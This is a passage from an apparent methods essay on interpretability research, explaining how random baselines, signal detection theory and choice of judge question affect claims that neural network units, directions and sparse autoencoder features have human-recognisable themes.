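Liu and colleagues told participants to expect a face or letter in half of the images, so the 34% partly reflects that expectation. A study prompted by claims about the Shroud of Turin better shows how much instructions can matter. The researchers showed people a picture of plain linen. Participants told only that the cloth might contain words reported two religious words in total. Those told that the cloth had religious importance reported 12, and those also given suggestions of possible religious words reported 37. All the groups saw the same linen, so if they were otherwise comparable, the instructions caused the difference.

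*Signal detection theory* separates how well a judge can tell whether a set of images has a theme from how willing the judge is to say "yes, it does". It assumes that each set gives the judge an impression of a theme, which can be weak or strong. Sets with a theme give stronger impressions on average, but some sets without one give equally strong impressions. The judge says "yes" whenever the impression is stronger than a cut-off, called the criterion. Lowering the criterion raises both the hit rate and the false-positive rate.

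In the standard model, impressions from random sets follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Impressions from sets with a theme follow the same distribution shifted up by an amount *d′*, called sensitivity. If *H* is the hit rate, *F* the false-positive rate and *z* the function that converts a proportion into the matching point on the standard normal distribution, then

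*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*) and *c* = −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)].

Here *c* measures bias. It is zero when the judge makes both kinds of error equally often, and negative when the judge leans towards "yes".

The best criterion depends on how common themes are. For each impression, a judge can compare how likely it is to come from a set with a theme and how likely it is to come from a random set. The ratio of the two is the likelihood ratio. To keep the total cost of errors as low as possible, the judge should say "yes" when

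likelihood ratio > (share of random sets ÷ share of sets with a theme) × (cost of a false positive ÷ cost of a miss).

If both errors are equally bad and half of the sets are random, the threshold is 1, so the judge should say "yes" whenever a theme is the more likely explanation. In the NeuroCartography trial, 86% of the sets contained a cluster, which lowers the threshold to 0.14/0.86 = 0.16. A judge who knew this should say "yes" even to an impression that a random set is six times more likely to produce than a set with a cluster, because so few of the sets are random.

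The change in criterion can have a large effect on the false-positive rate. The table gives the rates for ideal judges who know the mix and treat both errors as equally costly:

| Sensitivity (*d′*) | False positives, 50% of sets have a theme | Hits, 50% have a theme | False positives, 86% have a theme | Hits, 86% have a theme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31% | 69% | 91% | 99% |
| 2 | 16% | 84% | 46% | 97% |
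| 3 | 7% | 93% | 19% | 98% |

At a sensitivity of 2, the false-positive rate almost triples, from 16% to 46%, even though the judge's ability to tell random sets from real ones hasn't changed. A researcher who looked only at false positives might wrongly conclude that this ability had declined.

These figures describe ideal judges, not the workers in the trial. The workers' instructions did not include the 86% figure, and 11 sets gave them little chance to work it out. They may also have had their own views about how much each kind of error mattered. Someone earning $1 for a questionnaire might worry that repeatedly answering "no group" would look careless, and that worry would lower the criterion further. The trial used only one mix of sets, so it could not test how expectation affects judgements of network images. That effect is inferred from theory and from other settings.

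A readiness to see patterns may be sensible. When patterns are common, or missing one would be harmful, people *should* accept weak evidence. Someone who thinks there may be a tiger in the grass does better to leave than to wait for proof. Similarly, when 86% of sets have a theme, a judge with a sensitivity of 2 is right 91% of the time with the lower criterion, but only 84% of the time with the criterion suited to an even mix. Saying "yes" to every set without looking would be right 86% of the time. A researcher exploring a network may also prefer too many leads to too few, provided that later tests remove the false ones.

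The objection is right about individual decisions, but a criterion that suits one mix of units can give a badly wrong count in another. Suppose the judge keeps the lower criterion and moves to a network in which only 20% of units have a theme. The judge will report a theme in 97% of those units and 46% of the rest, or 56% of all units. If the researcher publishes that total as the share of interpretable units, it will be almost three times the true share.

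The simplest change is to use equal numbers of random sets and sets with a theme, tell the judges so, and reward correct "no" answers as much as correct "yes" answers. Researchers can also ask judges to rate their confidence on a scale instead of answering yes or no. They can then count hits and false positives at several cut-offs and estimate sensitivity separately from bias.

### Testing the causes on network images

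A study could compare the causes by changing one part of the design at a time and keeping the judges and images as similar as possible. If the number of possible themes is the main cause, raising the minimum group size from three neurons to five should remove most false groups. If real resemblance matters more, false groups should become rarer when the six neurons in each random set come from different layers and respond to different classes, and people who look at the same random set should tend to give it the same label.

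If perception has a large effect, judges should report more false themes in feature visualisations than in photographic crops for the same units, although the shared look of optimised images could produce the same result. Researchers could separate these two explanations by including visualisations made with several different procedures. To test the effect of expectation, they could tell one group of judges that half the sets are random and another group that 14% are, then show both groups the same mix. If expectation only moves the criterion, the second group should have more hits and more false positives, but the same *d′*.

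The effects may not be additive, because a judge with a low criterion will also accept weaker chance resemblances. A study with enough judges should therefore test some of the changes together, for example by pairing each set of instructions with each minimum group size.

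## Choosing what the random comparison holds fixed

The random sets discussed so far contain images or neurons that nobody chose for a shared cause. Researchers also use "random" for directions in a trained network, for untrained networks, and for sparse autoencoders with some parts fixed at arbitrary values. These comparisons can give very different baselines. In one experiment, two people both found a pattern in 14% of sets of sentences drawn at random, and in 82% of sets picked out by a random direction.

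Both figures are valid baselines, but for different claims. Each comparison keeps some parts of the original procedure and replaces others with something arbitrary. If the real score is higher than the baseline, the researcher can credit the difference only to the parts they replaced.

### Six comparisons called random

The simplest comparison uses random images. Judges see as many images as they would for a real unit, from the same collection and cropped to the same size, but not selected by activation. This holds fixed the judges' habits and the collection's common subjects, such as ImageNet's many dogs. If judges report themes more often in a neuron's top images than in the random ones, ranking by that neuron's activation selects images that are more alike than the collection in general.

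A claim about groups of neurons should be tested against random groups of neurons. Each neuron keeps its own top images, so the images for any one neuron still resemble each other, and only the grouping is random. If the real groups score higher, the method groups neurons whose images look more alike than those of neurons picked at random from the whole network. But a method could do this just by choosing neurons from the same layer.

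Matched random groups deal with that problem. The researcher draws each random group from the same layer as the real one, with a similar mix of classes among the top images, and presents both with the same kind of image, crop size and number of images per neuron. But matching too closely can hide a real success. Suppose a method groups five neurons that respond to dogs. If every random group also contains only dog neurons, the comparison tests whether the method found something more specific than "dogs". That is a fair test of a claim about dog faces, but not of a claim that the method puts dog neurons together.

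With random directions, the researcher replaces each neuron with an arbitrary weighted combination of all the neurons in its layer. To choose the weights, they draw a number from a normal distribution for each neuron, then rescale the numbers so that their squares add up to 1. In a layer of 256 neurons, a typical weight is 1/√256, or about 0.06, so no single neuron dominates. They then rank the images by activation along this direction, as they would for a neuron.

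An untrained network has the same architecture as the trained one but random weights. The researcher repeats the whole procedure on it, including any step that searches for interpretable directions.

The last comparison applies to sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions from a long list. An SAE's encoder computes how active each direction should be, and its decoder stores the directions and adds up the active ones. A researcher can fix either part at random values and train the other.

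| Comparison | What it keeps | What it destroys | What a higher real score shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random images | Judges, image collection, crop size | Selection by activation | The unit's top images are more alike than images in general |
| Random groups of units | Each unit's own top images | The grouping, and any tendency to group by layer or class | The method groups units that look more alike than units from the whole network |
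| Matched random groups | Each unit's top images, layer, class mix, image style | Only the grouping within those limits | The method finds relations beyond layer, class and style |
| Random directions | Trained network, images, ranking by activation | The particular directions under study | Those directions are easier to interpret than arbitrary ones |
| Untrained network | Architecture, input data, the whole analysis | The learned weights | Training raised the score |
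| SAE with frozen parts | Trained network, input data, the rest of the SAE | What the SAE would have learned in the frozen part | Learning that part raised the score |

The most important difference between the real and random sets is whether the images were selected because they share a cause. When a researcher draws images or groups of units at random, any theme across the set is accidental. A judge who reports one has produced a false positive, even if all the images show dogs.

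With a random direction, an untrained network or a partly frozen SAE, a single function still selects all the images in a set. Images that give the same function a high value may really resemble each other, so a judge who reports a theme may be right, and a high score does not measure how often judges make mistakes. A high score does show that a procedure can reach it without whatever the researcher randomised, so the score alone is not evidence for what was randomised.

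A short piece of geometry shows why even an arbitrary function can select similar images. Let *φ*(*x*) be the list of a layer's activations for image *x*, and let *v* be any direction of length 1. For two images *x* and *y*,

|*v* · *φ*(*x*) − *v* · *φ*(*y*)| ≤ ‖*φ*(*x*) − *φ*(*y*)‖.

If the layer responds to two images in nearly the same way, their activations will be nearly the same along every direction, including a random one. So if one photograph of a striped cat ranks near the top for a random direction, other photographs with similar activations will tend to rank near the top too.

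### Are neurons easier to interpret than random directions?

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, questioned the habit of studying neurons one at a time. They used a network that classifies handwritten digits and AlexNet, an early ImageNet classifier. For each network, they searched images not used in training for those that most strongly activated single neurons, then did the same for random directions. They concluded that the images for random directions were just as meaningful as those for neurons.

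For one random direction in the digit network, the top nine images were all handwritten 2s. If all ten digits are equally common, nine digits chosen at random will all match only about once in 100 million tries, so the resemblance was too strong to be a coincidence.

But the evidence that random directions were *as* interpretable as neurons was weak, because it consisted of the researchers' own inspection of the images. They report no blind judges and no sets of random images. They also gave either-or labels to one neuron and to one random direction, which they described as "sensitive to upper straight stroke, or lower round stroke". A viewer who accepts such labels has more ways to find a theme in any set of images.

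Four years later, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, tested the same idea with an automatic score and got the opposite result. The method counts a unit as a detector for a concept when its active regions overlap enough with the regions people have labelled as that concept. The labels covered 1,197 concepts, including colours, textures, objects and scenes. A layer's score was the number of different concepts with at least one detector.

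They applied this to the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained to classify scenes. They replaced the layer's 256 neurons with 256 random directions at right angles to each other, which amounts to rotating the space of activations. If *f*(*x*) is the layer's output and *Q* the rotation, the new output is *Q f*(*x*). The number of different concepts with a detector fell by 80%. Smaller rotations caused smaller falls.

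A rotation does not remove any information. Suppose the rest of the network computes its answer as *g*(*f*(*x*)). If it first reverses the rotation, it gives exactly the same answer as before:

*g*(*Q*ᵀ*Q f*(*x*)) = *g*(*f*(*x*)).

In *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, a longer version of the study, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) also checked whether a network could learn from the rotated activations. They retrained the upper layers from scratch and reached 51.7% accuracy with the rotation and 51.9% without it. They also repeated the rotation ten times on each of two other AlexNets, one trained on scenes and one on ImageNet, and the number of concepts dropped in both. Training had therefore aligned many concepts with individual neurons, although the network could have performed nearly as well without that alignment.

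These results are compatible with those of Szegedy and colleagues because the two methods measure different things. A person sees only the few images at the very top of the ranking. Network Dissection counts every position where the activation is in its highest 0.5%, across the whole collection. Suppose heads cover 1% of the labelled area, and a random direction's top ten images all show heads. Further down the ranking the direction responds to other things, so only 8% of its active area overall falls on heads. The overlap score is then

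(0.08 × 0.5%) / (0.5% + 1% − 0.08 × 0.5%) = 0.027,

which is below the threshold of 0.04. A viewer would call this direction a head detector, and Network Dissection would not. Zhou and colleagues found real cases like this. For heads, the top patches for one random direction looked highly consistent, but the score over the whole collection was lower than for the best single neuron.

A person can accept any theme, including an either-or one, while Network Dissection requires a match with one concept on its list. Network Dissection also counts each concept only once, so 50 directions that all detect sky add one to the total. An 80% drop in the number of concepts therefore does not mean that 80% fewer directions have a theme.

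The difference in training data is unlikely to explain the disagreement, since the fall also occurred in an AlexNet trained on ImageNet. More likely, random directions often have convincing top images but match familiar concepts less well across all the images that activate them. Neither experiment shows how often blind judges would see a theme in each case.

### What blind judges found in a language model

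Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) ran the missing comparison in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, using sentences instead of images. BERT is a language model that turns a sentence into lists of numbers. Its final layer produces 768 numbers for a special marker that represents the whole sentence, and the researchers treated each of these numbers as a neuron. They then ranked about 625,000 sentences from four datasets.

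Each judge saw ten sentences and decided whether at least three shared a pattern, which could be a subject, a phrase or even a similar length. The ten were the top sentences for a neuron, the top sentences for a random direction, or sentences chosen at random from the same dataset. Judges knew which dataset the sentences came from, but not whether BERT's activations had selected them. Two people judged each set:

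| Source of the ten sentences | Number of sets | Both found a pattern | Only one did | Neither did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% | 12% |
| Random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% | 0% |
| Chosen at random | 29 | 14% | 38% | 48% |

The result for neurons depends on the baseline. Neurons have an advantage of 66 percentage points over random sentences, so selection by activation clearly produces sets with more in common, but they have no advantage over random directions. With so few sets, researchers could have missed a real difference of 10 or even 20 points between neurons and random directions, though that would still be small compared with the 66-point gap.

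The same judges found far fewer patterns in randomly chosen sentences, so the 82% is not a false-positive rate. Treating it as one would lead a researcher to conclude, wrongly, that the judges had imagined nearly every pattern they saw in the neurons' sentences.

The false-positive rate on the random sets also depends on how the researcher combines the judges' answers. Both judges found a pattern in four of the 29 sets, and exactly one did in 11. Individual judges therefore gave 19 positive answers out of 58, a rate of 33%. Counting only the sets where both judges found a pattern reduced the rate to 14%. The same rule must apply to the neurons, where the rate for individual judges was 84%.

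Even a pattern that passes the random-sentence baseline may not describe what a neuron does in general. When Bolukbasi and colleagues searched questions from Quora, the sentences that most strongly activated neuron 221 were about the meaning of songs. The top sentences from Wikipedia described historical events and often began with a date, while those from novels were about characters taking out documents, business cards and a walkie-talkie. On average, a neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns across the four datasets they searched.

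The researchers traced this partly to how BERT arranges sentences. Similar sentences tend to have similar activations, so the top of almost any ranking contains a cluster with something in common. Each dataset also occupies its own part of the activation space, so the same direction reaches a different cluster in each. A few unusual sentences also recur across rankings. Among the Quora questions, the 1% with the most atypical activations filled 48% of the places in the neurons' top tens. These outliers don't fully explain the patterns, which remained when the researchers left them out.

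In image studies, researchers should also repeat the comparison on a second image collection, drawing new top images and new random images from it, because a theme may reflect which photographs the first collection happened to contain.

Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, searched for directions that were more interpretable than neurons. They measured interpretability automatically, as the average visual similarity between the five images that most strongly activate a direction. In an early layer of ResNet50, an image classifier, they clustered the activations of many images and took the centre of each cluster as a candidate direction. These directions scored higher than the neurons and the directions found by several standard statistical methods and a simple SAE.

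So neurons are a poor upper limit, and random directions may be a demanding lower one. But clustering may score well partly because it selects for something close to what the index measures. It groups images with similar activations, and in an early layer such images are likely to look alike. Comparing clusters with neurons also does not show whether training created the clusters. The index is only a rough substitute for human judgement. When the researchers tested its similarity measure against people's choices about images, the two agreed reasonably well only for early layers, which is why the study used one.

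### Networks that never learned anything

The strongest current evidence on untrained networks comes from automated scores of features in language models. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025, published at ICLR 2026), Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained SAEs on the activations of Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Another language model then described each SAE feature and tried to use the description to recognise where the feature was active. A feature gets a high score if its description makes this easy.

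They built several random versions of each model, which differed in what they kept. One used the model's weights from just before training began. Another replaced every weight with random noise that had the same average and spread as the trained weights in that part of the model. A third did the same but kept the trained embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token (a word or part of a word) when it enters the model. This version is still partly trained, because its embeddings contain information about which words are similar.

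The researchers also ran a control that removed the information in the text by giving the trained model fresh random noise in place of each token's embedding. The word "dog" produced a different input every time it appeared, so no feature could respond to it consistently.

The control scored close to chance. In many settings, the random models scored much closer to the trained model than to the control. The score can therefore detect when a feature has no consistent relation to the text, but it often doesn't show whether the model has learned anything.

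A random network can produce describable features because it still passes on what it receives. Suppose each input *x* is a sum of a few active causes, such as which word is present. If *z* lists how active each cause is and the columns of *D* hold their directions, then *x* = *Dz*. A layer that multiplies its input by random weights *W* gives

*Wx* = (*WD*)*z*.

The causes in *z* are the same, and only their directions have changed. An SAE may therefore still find them and produce a feature for a particular word, even though the weights are random. Real networks also contain non-linear steps. In small simulations, Heap and colleagues found signs that random networks might make activations easier to split into a few parts. They do not claim to know which effect explains their main result.

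They did find a difference that the scores had missed. For each feature, they measured how its activation was spread over different tokens. If *p*ₜ is the share of the activation that falls on token *t*, the entropy is

*H* = −Σ *p*ₜ log₂ *p*ₜ.

A feature that responds only to "the" has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has an entropy of 3. In the trained models, entropy rose in later layers, as it should if features there respond to broader ideas. It was usually lower in the random models, so many of their features responded to only one or a few tokens. Such features are easy to describe, so they can score well without being interesting. High entropy alone doesn't show that features are good either, since entropy was consistently high for the control with random inputs.

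Other experiments have found clearer gaps between trained and random models. Heap and colleagues acknowledge that in 2023 Bricken and colleagues used similar scores to tell trained from random models, working with a one-layer language model. Karvonen and colleagues found that SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones. In the Pythia models, the gap narrowed as model size increased. The larger models also had larger SAEs, and Heap and colleagues suggest that these may have narrower features that are easier to recognise. If so, the gap may have narrowed partly because high scores became easier to get.

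The result therefore varies with the model and the data, so a researcher can't assume in advance whether an untrained network will score as well as a trained one. Heap and colleagues tested only one family of models and one collection of text. They say that trained models may contain information that random ones lack, but they found that a high average score doesn't prove this.

### Sparse autoencoders with random parts

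Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained language model and randomised parts of the SAE instead. Their main tests used a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, a small model from Google, with 73,728 features per SAE. They built three baselines:

- In the frozen decoder, each feature's direction stays at its random starting value, while the encoder learns when to activate it.
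- In the soft-frozen decoder, each direction can move, but its cosine similarity to the starting direction must stay at or above 0.8. The encoder again learns freely.
- In the frozen encoder, the random weights that determine what activates each feature stay fixed. The SAE learns only an activation threshold for each feature and the decoder.

The paper's summary compares the baselines with a fully trained SAE on three tests of interpretability and usefulness. In an automated test of how well descriptions predict a feature's activity, the baselines scored 0.87 and the trained SAE scored 0.90. In a probing test, which checks whether a single feature can identify a concept such as positive sentiment, the baselines scored 0.69 and the trained SAE 0.72. In an editing test, the scores were 0.73 for the baselines and 0.72 for the trained SAE. This test checks, for example, whether changing the SAE's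 features can make the model place Paris in Japan without also changing its answer about which language people speak there.

These figures are accurate but do not all come from the same baseline. The detailed results for one common SAE design are less even:

| Version of the SAE | Variation in activations explained | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
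| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The 0.69 for probing came from the frozen decoder, which did much worse than the trained SAE at editing, and the 0.73 for editing came from the soft-frozen decoder, which did worse at probing. Korznikov and colleagues made 30 comparisons for each measure, across two models, three layers and two SAE designs. The trained SAE was significantly better in 21 of them for probing, 20 for editing and all 30 for variation explained. "Nearly matches" is fair for particular pairs of scores, but no baseline matched the trained SAE on every measure.

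The interpretability result also needs care, because the scorer is shown the passages that activate a feature, and the encoder determines those passages. With either kind of frozen decoder, the encoder is trained normally, so a high score shows that a feature can be easy to describe even when its decoder direction is random or nearly so, but not that a random pattern of activity is easy to describe. The frozen encoder tests that more directly, and only about 30% of its features scored above 0.7, where guessing gives 0.5. The soft-frozen version of the same design averaged 0.88.

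The soft-frozen decoder is less random than its name suggests, too. Suppose *r* is a feature's random starting direction, and *f* is a meaningful direction at right angles to it. The rules allow the SAE to learn

*w* = 0.8*r* + 0.6*f*,

which has a cosine similarity of 0.8 to the starting direction and 0.6 to the meaningful one. In this layer, which has 2,304 dimensions, two unrelated random directions typically have a cosine similarity of only about 0.02 in either direction from zero. A feature can therefore learn a great deal and still satisfy the limit.

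Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a random starting direction has almost no chance of reaching a similarity of 0.8 with any given meaningful direction, but a partial match may be enough to score well. They also tried stricter limits. At 0.95, which still allows a similarity of 0.31 to a new direction, the probing score fell only from 0.66 to 0.64 and the editing score from 0.73 to 0.68. This supports their view that the tests are not very sensitive to what the decoder learns.

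Another weakness of probing, they point out, is that it searches tens of thousands of features for the one that best separates texts with a concept from texts without it. With that many candidates, some will match a concept by chance, just as a judge who can choose any theme will often find one.

A random baseline shows how well a procedure can score without learning something, but not whether the full procedure finds the true features. To test that, Korznikov and colleagues created artificial activations from 3,200 known directions. When some directions were much more common than others, four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variation. Three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true directions, mostly the common ones, and the fourth recovered 43%. These percentages may not apply to real models, because the artificial data left out the correlations between features that real networks have.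 But they show that an SAE can reproduce activations fairly well with mostly the wrong directions.

A random direction is also at an unfair disadvantage if it lacks the threshold that an SAE feature has. The threshold sets the feature's activation to zero when it is low, while a plain random direction responds at least slightly to almost everything. In 2023, researchers gave random directions a similar threshold in an early layer of the smallest Pythia model, and the learned directions still scored higher. In another part of the model, the learned directions had no advantage over neurons on a combined score, but did better when the researchers scored strongly activating passages and randomly chosen ones separately. A fair comparison has to match the threshold and the choice of test examples as well as the number of features.

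The frozen-SAE and untrained-network results mostly concern language models and automated scores, so they can't give a baseline for people looking at images. In one small exception, Korznikov and colleagues compared trained SAEs for CLIP, a model that links images with text, to SAEs with entirely random weights by inspecting the images that activated rare features. Some trained features in two of the four layers had clearer themes. Many in the other two were ambiguous, and the difference from the random SAEs was not always sharp. The inspection was informal and did not include a count from blind judges.

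### Matching the comparison to the claim

Suppose a researcher claims that a clustering method finds related neurons. The claim is about the grouping, so the comparison should change only the grouping. Matched random groups do this by keeping the same trained network, the same neurons and the same images for each neuron.

A simple way to make random groups is to shuffle the neurons among the existing clusters within each layer. If a layer has 40 clusters of five neurons, the researcher pools the 200 neurons and deals them into 40 new groups of five. The shuffled groups contain the same neurons and images as the real ones. About 19% of them will include at least two neurons from the same original cluster, so the researcher should redraw those groups. If neurons in a layer fall into broad types, such as animals and buildings, shuffling within each type also keeps the class mix similar.

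Suppose judges report a theme in 70% of the real clusters, 45% of the shuffled groups and 20% of groups drawn from the whole network. The method's advantage over groups from the whole network is 50 points, but half comes from using neurons in the same layer. Only the remaining 25 points support the claim that the method finds related neurons within a layer.

An untrained network would be the wrong comparison here because its neurons can also be related. For instance, two of them may happen to respond to the same edges. If the clustering method correctly found those pairs, it would score well on the untrained network, and the researcher might wrongly count that against the method.

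Random images are too weak a comparison for testing whether training created the features a researcher has found, because the architecture and the input data could produce a theme without any training. Random directions in the trained network don't test this either, because they also reflect whatever the network learned. If they score as well as the neurons, the neurons may not be special, but training could still be responsible for both scores.

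Testing a claim that the patterns come from training requires a comparison with an untrained network of the same architecture. The researcher should repeat every step on that network, including fitting a new sparse autoencoder, choosing new top images and writing new descriptions. They should use several sets of random weights, since any one set could be unusual, and report whether those weights match the scale of the trained ones. For a language model, they should also report whether they kept the trained embeddings.

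If 90% of features have a clear theme in the trained network and 85% do in the untrained ones, the score gives little evidence that training created those features. Training could still have created more than 5% of them. It could have replaced every simple texture detector with an object detector, and judges might find both equally easy to describe.

The researcher therefore also needs to measure the property that training supposedly added. To test whether features respond to objects and not just textures, the researcher could show judges new images in which the object stays the same and the texture changes. For a claim about one feature, the researcher could run the same images through both networks and look for a feature in the untrained network with almost the same pattern of activity. If there is one, training was not necessary to produce that pattern.

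## Choosing the question and the judge

Even with well-matched random sets, the baseline depends on the question judges are asked. Someone who would never suggest "round things" as the theme of six photographs may still agree that the phrase fits when a researcher proposes it, and might pick at random when asked which photograph is the odd one out. A baseline measured with one question therefore can't be used with another.

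Researchers commonly ask one of six questions:

| Question | Chance level | What unrelated images would score |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a theme? | None fixed | However often judges say "yes" to random sets |
| How clear is the theme? | None fixed | The average rating of random sets, which may be well above the lowest mark |
| What is the theme? | None fixed | The share of random sets that judges give a name to |
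| Does this phrase fit? | None fixed | How often judges approve a phrase that belongs to another unit |
| Which image is the intruder? | 1 in *n*, so 20% with five images | The same 1 in *n*, on average |
| Which images belong together? | About 2% for finding the exact group in the NeuroCartography trial | The share of random sets in which judges pick a group |

The 2% is one in 42, the number of answers a worker in that trial could give. Six neurons contain 20 groups of three, 15 of four and six of five, and the remaining answer is "no group".

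### Asking whether there is a theme, and how clear it is

With a yes-or-no question, each judge decides how much resemblance is enough. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) used a strict standard in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*. They trained SAEs on the attention layers of language models, which move information between words, and two of the authors together inspected 30 randomly chosen features per SAE. To count as interpretable, a feature needed something like a clear pattern in all 20 of the passages that activated it most, and in passages that activated it less. In GPT-2 Small, 80% of features passed on average, ranging from 60% to 97% across layers.

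Requiring 20 matches rules out most coincidences. If one passage in ten mentions sport, 20 unrelated passages will almost never all mention it. But if nine in ten are written in formal prose, 20 unrelated passages will all share that property 12% of the time. A strict rule therefore excludes narrow false themes better than broad ones, so judges also need to know how specific a theme must be.

Kissane and colleagues expected errors in both directions, since raters might be overconfident about a polysemantic feature or miss a pattern too abstract to notice. They describe no random condition, so they could not estimate how common either error was. Their 95% confidence interval for the layer that scored 60% runs from 41% to 77%, but it accounts only for chance variation in which 30 features were sampled, so it would be just as wide if the raters had imagined every pattern.

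A rating scale records more than a yes or no, but has the same problem. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) compared a standard SAE with a gated SAE, a new design that decides separately whether a feature is active and how strongly. Five raters judged 150 features from one language model, and seven judged 192 from another. They saw the features in random order, almost always without knowing which SAE or part of the model each came from. They wrote an explanation if they had one, then answered "yes", "maybe" or "no" to whether the feature was interpretable.

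The researchers scored these answers 2, 1 and 0, and compared gated and standard features that the same rater had judged from the same place in the model. Gated features scored 0.13 higher on average, with a 90% interval from 0 to 0.26, so the researchers could not show conclusively that they were better. The comparison is fairly safe without random sets because each rater judged both kinds, so a generous rater would have raised both scores. However, it doesn't show how many of the "yes" answers were right, and the researchers describe no random condition in their method.

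A recent pilot shows how much ratings can depend on the judge. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested three ways of making pictures for features of DINOv3, an image network. MACO optimises an image directly. DiffExplainer steers an image generator through a text prompt, and their own method, EnergyDPS, steers one with the feature's activation. For each of 100 features and each method, four people and two AI models saw four pictures in a grid. They described the shared theme and rated its clarity from 1 to 4:

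| Method | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Person 4 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini-3-flash-lite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MACO | 2.77 | 1.97 | 1.02 | 2.31 | 2.09 | 2.57 |
| DiffExplainer | 1.77 | 1.85 | 2.24 | 1.31 | 2.14 | 1.90 |
| EnergyDPS | 2.90 | 2.31 | 3.57 | 2.73 | 2.90 | 3.09 |

All six judges preferred EnergyDPS, which is good evidence that its grids looked better to judges. The ratings are much less stable. Person 3 must have given MACO the lowest mark for at least 98 of the 100 features, while person 1 rated it almost as highly as EnergyDPS. The published human averages (1.92 for MACO, 1.95 for DiffExplainer and 2.92 for EnergyDPS) differ from simple averages of the four people (2.02, 1.79 and 2.88), so the order of the two weaker methods depends on which averages one uses.

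The scale may have caused some of the disagreement. A mark of 1 meant either that the judge could not see a shared concept or that the images were too unclear. A judge could therefore give a low mark to unclear pictures that shared a real theme, and might give a higher mark to clear pictures that were similar only by chance. EnergyDPS uses a generator trained on natural images, so its pictures may have had an advantage unrelated to the features.

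Random sets could have been used to measure this advantage, but no random sets are described in the pilot. A researcher could build them separately for each method by putting pictures for four different features into one grid. If these mixed grids averaged 2.0 for EnergyDPS and 1.3 for MACO, 0.7 points of the gap between the methods could come from how the pictures look.

The instructions to the AI models also revealed part of the answer. They described the grid as "four related sub-images" and required a concept every time, so a low score was the only way to indicate doubt. Showing judges a suggested theme causes a similar problem. In *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (2025), paid workers rated the consistency and clarity of concepts from 1 to 5, but they saw a summary of each concept beside its three examples, so their ratings partly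 measured whether they accepted the summary.

### Asking for a name

A judge who has to name the theme can't rely on a vague feeling that the images go together. Researchers can also check whether the named theme is trivial, and test it later. But people can find a name for almost anything if they think they must. In the user study for *Towards Better Generalization and Interpretability in Unsupervised Concept-Based Models* (2025), participants described a concept in one or two words, or wrote "no pattern" if they could not. If such a study included random sets, the share of random sets that received a name would be the false-positive rate.

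Researchers often check names by asking whether different judges give similar ones. Zhou, Luo and colleagues turned each description into a vector with CLIP and measured how far the descriptions of the same grid were spread out, giving more weight to judges who had rated the theme as clearer. In its usual form, this weighted variance is

*V* = Σ *w*ᵢ‖*e*ᵢ − *ē*‖² / Σ *w*ᵢ,

where *e*ᵢ is the vector for judge *i*'s description, *w*ᵢ is that judge's rating and *ē* is the weighted average of the vectors. Lower values mean closer agreement. EnergyDPS had the lowest variance at 0.251, followed by DiffExplainer at 0.264 and MACO at 0.292. Yet three of the four people had rated MACO's themes as clearer than DiffExplainer's, so clarity and agreement are not interchangeable.

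Checking whether judges agree helps expose themes that only one person can see. If three judges each independently invent a theme in 30% of random sets, all three will do so in only 2.7% of sets, and they will rarely choose the same name. But agreement can't rule out a coincidence that everyone notices, like the round patches that might lead most workers to write "circles".

In the BERT experiment, two judges erring independently at the individual rate of 33% would both have reported a pattern in about three of the 29 random sets of sentences. They both did so in four. This suggests that their false positives were mostly independent, although 29 sets are too few to be sure, and images may differ from sentences. A study that uses agreement between judges as evidence should compare it with the same judges' agreement on random sets.

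### Asking judges to confirm a phrase

It is quicker to show judges a phrase and ask whether it fits. Zhou and colleagues used this method in their longer study of Network Dissection to compare automatic labels for units with labels written by people. Workers on Mechanical Turk saw 15 images with highlighted patches and voted on whether a phrase described most of the patches. They did not know whether a person or the program had supplied the phrase.

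In the last convolutional layer, workers approved 91% of the human labels and 71% of the automatic ones. In the first layer, they approved 82% and 37%. These gaps probably exaggerate the difference in quality, because only the human labels had already passed a similar vote. The researchers had used that vote to decide which units were interpretable, and they tested only those units.

The larger difficulty is that the approval rate has no baseline. Workers might have approved phrases belonging to other units in 5% of cases or in 35%. If it was 35%, the program's 37% in the first layer would be almost no evidence that its phrases fit their units. The description of the experiment includes no mismatched phrases, although they would have been easy to add, since any phrase could have been shown with the wrong unit.

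Broad labels are a particular risk. In *Disentangling Neuron Representations with Concept Vectors*, O'Mahony, Andrearczyk and colleagues (2023) asked eight people whether they agreed with the labels of four sets of images, and 31 of the 32 answers (97%) were yes. The one objection came from an expert who wanted to replace "curvy" with "sinusoidal". Many unrelated photographs contain something curvy, so a judge could easily have approved that label for a random set.

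A researcher can fix this by pairing half the sets with their own phrase and half with a phrase from another unit in the same layer. A judge who approves everything then gets 50% right. The wrong phrases should be about as broad as the right ones, or judges could do well by rejecting the more specific phrases.

### Finding the intruder

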